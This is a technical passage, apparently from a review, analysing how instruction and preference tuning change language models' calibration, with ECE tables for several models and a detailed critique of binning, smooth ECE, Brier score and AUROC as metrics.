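At *H* = 1 the model gives every option the same probability, and at *H* = 0 it gives one option all of it. Tuning lowered this entropy in all nine combinations of model and exam. For Mistral-7B on MMLU it fell from 0.680 to 0.328, while accuracy only moved from 59.6% to 59.7%. Entropy takes no account of which option is correct, but a fall this large with no gain in accuracy suggests overconfidence. The ECE from the option probabilities points the same way:

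| Model | Exam | Options, base | Options, tuned | Stated, base | Stated, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Easy | 0.069 | 0.113 | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 0.044 | 0.213 | 0.408 | 0.298 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CommonsenseQA | 0.016 | 0.127 | 0.591 | 0.470 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 0.084 | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.119 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 0.012 | 0.223 | 0.366 | 0.354 |
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 0.051 | 0.152 | 0.249 | 0.276 |
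| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Easy | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.330 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 0.005 | 0.059 | 0.166 | 0.237 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CommonsenseQA | 0.077 | 0.115 | 0.240 | 0.159 |

Tuning worsened the calibration of the option probabilities in all nine cases but improved the calibration of stated confidence in six. Stated confidence still never had a lower ECE than the same model's option probabilities. The gap between the two narrowed in most cases, partly because the option probabilities had become less calibrated.

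The averages for Llama suggest why stated confidence improved on some exams and not on others:

| Exam | Base accuracy | Base stated confidence | Tuned accuracy | Tuned stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82.2% | 49.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8% | 46.8% | 75.9% | 91.1% |
| MMLU | 64.1% | 48.2% | 68.4% | 91.8% |

The base model averaged just under 50% on every exam and the tuned model just over 90%. Neither average followed the difficulty of the exam. If a model states *c*₁ on every question before tuning and *c*₂ afterwards, with *c*₂ higher, and its accuracy *a* stays the same, tuning lowers its ECE when

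$$a > \frac{c_1 + c_2}{2}$$

For Llama, the threshold is about (0.48 + 0.91)/2 ≈ 0.70. Llama's accuracy was above the threshold on ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA, where its stated ECE fell, and below the threshold on MMLU, where its stated ECE rose.

This could explain much of the conflict between the studies. Accuracy was at most 29% in the MMLU-Pro audit and exactly 25% when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option. A general rise in stated confidence makes calibration worse on tests like these, but it can improve calibration on easy questions about the model's own answers. So a change in ECE in either direction is weak evidence that tuning changed how well a model judges its own answers.

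The explanation does not fit every model. Tuned Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence on CommonsenseQA averaged only 39%, though it answered 82.5% of the questions correctly. Its ECE was still better than its base model's because the base model's stated confidence averaged 27%. Numbers this low may reflect the forced numeric format more than real uncertainty about the answers.

Model size may matter too. GPT-4 chose markedly less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the easier TriviaQA and SciQ, so its stated confidence responded to difficulty. Its ECE was still 0.350 when it stated a number. The audit's models had at most 8 billion parameters. Size alone doesn't fix the problem, though, since the tuned Qwen3 30B stated slightly worse percentages than the 4B model in the test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

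### Reward models that favour high confidence

Preference tuning might raise stated confidence because the reward model, which predicts what human raters will prefer, gives higher scores to confident replies. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this with pairs of answers, one marked as better, from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. They added a confidence rating from 0 to 10 to each answer, then compared the rewards for identical answers with high (7 to 10) and low (0 to 3) ratings.

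The reward model ArmoRM gave a higher score to the high-confidence version for 97% of the better answers and 87% of the worse ones. For Tulu 2 DPO 7B, a DPO model that can also serve as a reward model, the figures were 60% and 59%.

Preferring high confidence on the better answers is reasonable, since a good answer with a confidence of 2 out of 10 is badly calibrated. Some of the high-confidence choices on the worse answers may also be defensible, because a "worse" answer in such a dataset is not always wrong, but a rate of 87% is hard to justify.

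The bias was strong enough to outweigh answer quality. Without confidence scores, ArmoRM ranked the better answer higher in 92% of pairs. When Leng and colleagues attached a low confidence score to the better answer and a high one to the worse answer, the share fell to 41%. For the Tulu model, it fell from 75% to 64%.

They also compared two models trained only with supervised fine-tuning to versions further trained with RLHF or DPO. On CommonsenseQA, the supervised models' stated confidence covered a wider range, while the later versions mostly gave the highest scores. Both comparisons start after supervised fine-tuning, so they isolate the effect of the later stage better than a comparison with a base model. The results do not contradict the gains Cruz and colleagues found over base models, because supervised tuning might teach a model to give usable numbers and preference tuning might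 then push those numbers up.

Ordinary preference data rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so it is unclear how much this bias affects normal training. A reward model might favour confident wording in general, which might lead the language model to state higher numerical confidence too. Changing the reward provides better evidence. Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to favour high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, this lowered ECE by 0.064 compared with ordinary RLHF and raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. The accuracy gain could explain up to about 0.027 of that reduction, so more than half of it came from a change in stated confidence.

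### Counting repeated answers

Sampling answers measures a model's confidence without asking it to describe its own uncertainty. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this on Google's PaLM by drawing ten answers to each question and counting how many matched the answer the model gave at temperature 0. On TriviaQA, this count had an ECE of 0.052, compared with 0.205 for the likelihood of the answer's text. On unambiguous questions from Natural Questions, the ECEs were 0.103 and 0.141.

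Cole and colleagues report that counting repeated answers was especially effective for instruction-tuned models. This suggests that sampling can give usable confidence estimates for tuned models even when their likelihoods are poor. But outperforming likelihood does not show that these estimates are well calibrated. Cole and colleagues also sampled at temperature 0.5, so their figures do not describe the calibration of the model's unadjusted probabilities.

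The loss of calibration still appears when researchers sample answers instead of reading answer letters. Many of the tuned models that Nakkiran and colleagues sampled were overconfident, and the confidence estimates that Tian and colleagues computed from ten replies had a high ECE on SciQ and TruthfulQA.

Further reinforcement learning does not necessarily make sampled confidence worse. Yu and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They rewarded one version only for correct answers. They gave another version an added reward when correct answers agreed with the other samples and wrong answers disagreed with them. The table shows average ECE over four question sets.

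| Model | Before this training | Reward for correctness | With added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

In theory, a reward for correctness alone pushes a model towards giving the same answer every time, but here it hardly changed ECE. The paper calls the starting models "Base", but they appear to have been instruct models. Earlier post-training may already have made their answers too uniform, so this experiment could miss most of the damage to calibration.

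The ECE values also depend on how Yu and colleagues turn agreement into confidence, which they do by taking the exponential of the negative entropy of the answers. If seven samples in ten agree and the other three share a different answer, this gives a confidence of 0.54 instead of 0.70. A model whose most common answer is right exactly as often as it appears would therefore look underconfident. The comparison between training methods is more informative than the absolute values.

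Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model to report its confidence, then compared replies that gave the same answer in different words. The stated confidence still varied widely, so a single number may reflect the wording of the reply before it as well as the model's knowledge.

### Testing whether stated confidence follows difficulty

To find out whether tuning makes stated confidence better calibrated, researchers would have to test the same base and tuned models on easy and hard questions. Each model would answer freely, then state its confidence in that answer and, separately, in the alternatives. Base models would need a few examples of stated probabilities in the prompt, with varied numbers, so that unfamiliarity with the format was not mistaken for poor judgement. The researchers would also have to report how many replies contained a readable number, and repeat the test with other wordings.

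ECE on one exam would not be enough, because a model can do well by always stating a number that happens to suit that exam. A simple check is how far average confidence falls when accuracy falls:

$$\frac{\text{confidence on easy exam} - \text{confidence on hard exam}}{\text{accuracy on easy exam} - \text{accuracy on hard exam}}$$

For a well-calibrated model, this ratio is 1. Between ARC-Easy and MMLU, it was about 0.06 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and −0.10 for the tuned version. Each model stated nearly the same average confidence on both exams, though the exams differ greatly in difficulty, so the lower ECE after tuning on ARC-Easy is poor evidence of better self-knowledge.

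If tuning moved this ratio closer to 1 in many model pairs, and also made right answers more likely to receive higher numbers than wrong ones, it would be improving stated confidence in a way users could rely on. Testing the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning and after preference tuning would show which stage was responsible. Sampling answers from the same checkpoints would show whether tuning had also improved the model's distribution of answers, or only the numbers the model writes.

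## Binning and the choice of error metric

ECE depends on how researchers group the answers and which probabilities they include. Two researchers can therefore get different calibration errors from the same answers, even if they use the same prompt, template and source of confidence. The choice of metric could thus create, hide or reverse a calibration gap between base and tuned models.

### Errors that cancel within a bin

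Most studies use 10 or 15 bins of equal width. Suppose one bin covers confidences from 0.9 to 1.0 and contains all the answers on a test. The model gave 100 of them a confidence of 0.91, and all 100 are right. It gave another 100 a confidence of 0.99, and 90 are right.

- With one bin, mean confidence is 0.95 and accuracy is 190/200 = 0.95, so ECE is 0.
- With the bin split at 0.95, the lower half is underconfident by 0.09 and the upper half is overconfident by 0.09, so ECE is (0.5 × 0.09) + (0.5 × 0.09) = 0.09.

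*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, binning never overstates calibration error but can greatly understate it. For any set of bins, the paper constructs a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. In an experiment on a real image classifier after recalibration, the error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

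Cancellation can therefore flatter a model, but it cannot make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Top-answer ECE also has a lower limit that does not depend on the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\ge\; |\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}|$$

A tuned model with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.60 has an ECE of at least 0.30, no matter how the researcher draws the bins.

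Cancellation could still hide errors in a base model, but only if the model is underconfident at some confidence levels and overconfident at others close by. Even if finer bins doubled the ECE of 0.02 that Hu and colleagues measured for the base Gemma 3 12B, it would be 0.04, compared with 0.53 for the tuned version. Cancellation matters more when the base and tuned ECEs differ by only 0.01 or 0.02.

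### Noise in small samples

With a limited number of answers, chance pushes ECE up. The accuracy in each bin differs a little from its true value, and because ECE takes absolute values, these differences add up instead of averaging out. If a perfectly calibrated model has *n* answers in a bin at confidence *p*, the expected gap is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 answers near 0.5, this is 0.80 × 0.071 ≈ 0.056. With 500 answers at 0.95, it is 0.80 × 0.0097 ≈ 0.008.

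Base models usually spread their confidence over many bins, while tuned models put most answers in the highest-confidence bin, so a small test set tends to inflate the base model's ECE more. Noise also adds little to the ECE of a very overconfident model, because chance rarely changes the sign of a large gap between confidence and accuracy. In a small sample, noise is therefore more likely to hide a loss of calibration than to create a false one.

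In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated models whose true calibration error they knew. The usual ECE overstated the error most when the model was perfectly calibrated. With fewer than 500 answers, the error had to exceed 0.10 before a researcher could tell it from chance. Detecting an error of 0.02 required more than 10,000 answers. These thresholds are only a rough guide for language models, because the simulation spread confidence evenly from 0 to 1 and used a root-mean-square version of calibration error.

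By this standard, the voice-command and chat-template experiments were too small to detect small calibration errors, but the full MMLU test is large enough for most purposes. If a perfectly calibrated model spread its 14,042 answers evenly over eight bins, its expected ECE would be about 0.008. The base models with an ECE of 0.005 in *Mind the Gap* are therefore about as well calibrated as that test can show.

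### Equal-count bins and smooth ECE

Equal-width bins work poorly for tuned models because one or two bins can hold nearly all the answers. Equal-count bins hold the same number of answers each, so they divide the crowded range near 1.0 more finely. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) recommends them. In simulations based on ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave estimates closer to the true error for all three binned metrics they tested.

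Two of those metrics try to correct the usual ECE:

- The debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of the noise in each bin.
- The sweep estimator keeps adding equal-count bins for as long as accuracy rises, or at least does not fall, from each bin to the next.

The debiased estimator was more accurate for perfectly calibrated models and the sweep estimator for miscalibrated ones. Both did better than the usual ECE, but neither is ideal for comparing a well-calibrated base model with an overconfident tuned one.

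Equal-count bins have their own weakness when many answers share the same confidence. Nearly half of GPT-4o Mini's answers on MMLU had a confidence of exactly 1.0, so a scheme with ten equal-count bins would split those answers arbitrarily among about five bins. Stated confidence has the same problem because models tend to use only a few numbers.

Hard bin edges can also make ECE jump. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.899 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.901 and are always right. An edge at 0.9 separates them, so ECE is 0.099. If every confidence rises by 0.002, all the answers fall into one bin and ECE drops to 0.002. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) examines this discontinuity.

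Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, remove the edges. At each confidence level *t*, they combine the errors of all the answers and give more weight to those with a confidence close to *t*:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t,p_i)\,(y_i - p_i)\right| dt$$

Here *pᵢ* is the confidence in answer *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weight *K* is a bell curve of width σ, reflected at 0 and 1 so that none of it falls outside that range. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the method can set σ automatically by searching for the value that equals the resulting error.

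Smoothing reduces cancellation but does not remove it. In the example with confidences of 0.91 and 0.99, a smoothing width of 0.05 gives a smooth ECE of about 0.044, roughly halfway between the 0 and 0.09 from the two sets of bins.

Nakkiran and colleagues used smooth ECE with this width in their comparison of sampled answers, so bin edges cannot explain why their base models were well calibrated on short answers while many of their tuned models were not.

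### Top answer or all options

Suppose a tuned model gives a probability of 0.97 to its chosen option and 0.01 to each of the other three on every question. The chosen option is correct 70% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time.

- Top-answer ECE is 0.97 − 0.70 = 0.27.
- All-option ECE is (1/4 × 0.27) + (3/4 × 0.09) = 0.135.

The second figure is half the first because the probabilities add up to 1. If the model gives the top option 0.27 too much, it gives the others 0.27 too little in total. For *K* options and a top-answer gap of *g*, all-option ECE in this simple case is

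$$\frac{g+g}{K} = \frac{2g}{K}$$

With the ten options of MMLU-Pro, it would be only a fifth of top-answer ECE.

This affects comparisons with the GPT-4 figure, which uses the probabilities of all four letters. By the same calculation, the tuned model's 0.074 corresponds to a top-answer ECE of about 0.15, and the increase of 0.067 corresponds to an increase of about 0.13. Comparing OpenAI's figures directly with top-answer results from other studies therefore understates GPT-4's loss of calibration by about half.

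All-option ECE also depends more on the choice of bins. Normalised probabilities for four options always average 0.25, and exactly a quarter of the options are correct, so with a single bin every model would have an all-option ECE of 0, including one that was certain and always wrong.

Combining the options can also hide a preference for one letter, because overrating A can cancel out underrating D. Nixon and colleagues recommend calculating the error separately for each class, which here means each letter. When they recalibrated an image classifier by a common method, its ordinary ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but its class-by-class ECE fell only from 0.224 to 0.181.

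### Which ECE did the chat-template study use?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they sorted the probabilities of all four options into ten equal-width bins, but their results for letter probabilities fit top-answer scoring much better. The clearest case is the tuned Gemma 3 4B in its chat template, which was 58.1% accurate. The table compares its reported scores with those of an equally accurate model that is certain of every answer.

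| Metric | Reported | Certain model, top answer | Certain model, all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.421 | 0.419 | 0.209 |
| Brier score | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.209 |

A less confident model could not plausibly reach 0.421 with all-option scoring either. On four-option questions, all-option ECE can never exceed

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(1 - \text{average probability of the correct option}\bigr)$$

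An ECE of 0.421 would require the model to assign the correct option an average probability below 0.16. Random guessing would give it 0.25, and this model chose the correct option on more than half the questions.

The base version's Brier score of 0.197 also suggests top-answer scoring, under which it would be unremarkable. Under all-option scoring, a model could get a better score, 0.1875, by giving every option 0.25. It would be very odd for a model with an accuracy of 49.5% and an ECE of 0.062 to do worse than that.

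The paper links to no code that would show which metric the researchers used. If they scored every version the same way, the finding that tuned models were worse calibrated does not depend on the metric. The size of the calibration loss does depend on it, because top-answer figures must be roughly halved before they can be compared with GPT-4's.

### When accuracy changes the score

The GRPO results of Yaldiz and colleagues showed that the ECE of a nearly certain model falls when its accuracy rises. With confidence fixed at 0.98, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% lowers ECE from 0.38 to 0.18.

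Two tuned Qwen3 models from the chat-template study show the effect. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals average confidence if the scores are top-answer ECE and the model is overconfident in every bin.

| Tuned model | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 73.0% | 0.242 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.2% | 0.137 | 0.969 |

The two models were about equally confident, so the larger model's much lower ECE comes almost entirely from its higher accuracy.

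In comparisons of base and tuned models, this effect more often hides a loss of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuning raised accuracy in all six pairs they tested, which on its own would have lowered the ECE of an overconfident model. In plain text, tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 0.060 and its ECE by 0.051. If both versions were overconfident in every bin, average confidence rose by 0.111, more than twice the rise in ECE.

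The simplest safeguard is to report average confidence and accuracy alongside ECE. Cruz and colleagues similarly use a signed version of ECE, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence.

### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score needs no bins, but it mixes calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If *a*(*p*) is the model's true accuracy at confidence *p*, the expected Brier score is

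$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p-y)^2\bigr] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p-a(p))^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[a(p)\,(1-a(p))\bigr]}_{\text{remaining uncertainty}}$$

The calibration part is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. The other part, which Kumar and colleagues call the sharpness term, is small when the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones.

In the cancellation example, the model's confidence is off by 0.09 on every answer, so the calibration part of the Brier score is 0.09² = 0.0081. The remaining uncertainty is 0 for the answers at 0.91 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for those at 0.99, an average of 0.045. The two parts add up to 0.0531. Unlike the single-bin ECE, the Brier score includes the calibration error, but only as a small part of the total.

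The Brier score squares errors, so large ones count for much more. Its calibration part is at least the square of top-answer ECE, which for the tuned Gemma 3 4B means at least 0.421² ≈ 0.178, nearly as much as the base model's whole Brier score of 0.197. The tuned model's higher Brier score therefore reflects more than worse separation of right answers from wrong ones.

A calibration score alone can also make an uninformative model look good. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) therefore plots calibration together with sharpness. Smooth ECE diagrams without the sharpness measure made it hard to choose between two recalibration methods.

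### Measures of ranking

Several of the studies above report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, but AUROC does not measure calibration.

Suppose a model gives six right answers a confidence of 0.99 and four wrong ones 0.98. Its AUROC is 1, but its accuracy is 0.60 and its average confidence 0.986, so with equal-width bins its ECE is 0.386. Someone could use these scores to find the doubtful answers, but would be badly misled by reading them as probabilities.

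Cruz and colleagues used this measure to check whether models ranked people with an outcome above people without it. When they read income forecasts from answer letters, tuning did not lower AUROC in any of the eight model pairs, but it raised ECE in six. This supports the view that tuning mainly distorts the scale of a model's probabilities.

Their employment forecasts fit that view less well. Tuning lowered AUROC in four of the eight pairs, including from 0.86 to 0.60 for Mixtral 8x22B. Applying a single temperature to the final scores could not reverse those drops. ECE alone does not distinguish this damage from the kind that a temperature can repair.

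### Do other metrics change the result?

Four studies report two metrics for both base and tuned models. The table shows how often one metric improved after tuning while the other got worse.

| Study | Comparisons | Metrics | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, MMLU letters | 12 | ECE, Brier score | 0 |
| Cruz and colleagues, income and employment letters | 16 | ECE, Brier score | 2 |
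| Ganesh and colleagues, voice commands | 8 | ECE, Brier score | 1 |
| Huang and colleagues, translated exams | 12 | ECE, RMS error | 2 |

The 12 comparisons by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cover six tuned models, each with and without a chat template. Both metrics got worse in all 12. The worse Brier scores are more striking because the tuned models were more accurate, which would normally improve the score.

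All three disagreements between ECE and the Brier score are probably due to changes in ranking or accuracy rather than to binning. In the census forecasts, tuning raised ECE from 0.20 to 0.21 for Mistral 7B on income and from 0.08 to 0.14 for Yi 34B on employment. Both Brier scores improved slightly, but AUROC also rose, from 0.80 to 0.83 for Mistral and from 0.70 to 0.79 for Yi, which means the models ranked cases better. In the voice-command study, Qwen2.5 7B had a lower ECE but a slightly worse Brier score after tuning, and its accuracy had fallen by seven percentage points.

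The translated exams are harder to interpret. In the multilingual study, the variant of calibration error that Huang and colleagues report alongside ECE is root-mean-square (RMS) error:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Both disagreements involve Mistral-7B:

| Exam and tuning data | Base ECE | Tuned ECE | Base RMS | Tuned RMS |
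|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalMMLU, OpenHermes | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.041 | 0.036 |
| MMLU-ProX, Tulu 3 | 0.150 | 0.129 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

The RMS figures are not comparable with the ECE figures, so they do not establish real reversals. With the same bins and weights, RMS error is never lower than ECE, but the tuned Gemma 2 2B had an ECE of 0.317 and an RMS error of 0.071 on GlobalMMLU. The researchers must have used different bins, weights or scales for the two metrics, or averaged over languages differently. The differences in RMS error for Mistral are also only 0.005.

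The earlier label-smoothing study by Huang and colleagues has the same problem. After tuning on Alpaca, Gemma 2 2B had an ECE of 0.343 on MMLU but an RMS error of 0.180. Huang and colleagues compared tuned models with and without label smoothing in 27 combinations of model, tuning data and test. Smoothing lowered both errors in all 27, although one set of HellaSwag figures appears under two models, probably by a copying mistake. They also plotted how instruction tuning affected calibration under several metrics, but gave numbers only for the tuned models.

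Metrics can disagree much more when the models are alike. Nixon and colleagues ranked ten image classifiers with the same architecture using different calibration metrics. The average rank correlations between metrics (1 means identical order, 0 means unrelated orders) were between 0.43 and 0.62 on one set of photographs and between 0.11 and 0.35 on handwritten digits. The choice of metric could therefore easily decide which of several similar tuned models looks best calibrated.

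None of these studies shows that changing the bins alone can reverse whether a base model or its tuned version has the lower ECE. Cruz and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They calculated ECE with ten equal-width bins but drew calibration curves for their largest models with ten equal-count bins. For forecasts read from answer letters, the curves still showed underconfident base models and overconfident tuned ones. Changing the bins could still reverse the order where the two ECEs are close, as they were for Llama 3.1 8B on HellaSwag, but bin choice is not a realistic explanation for gaps of 0.1 or more in top-answer ECE on tests with thousands of questions.
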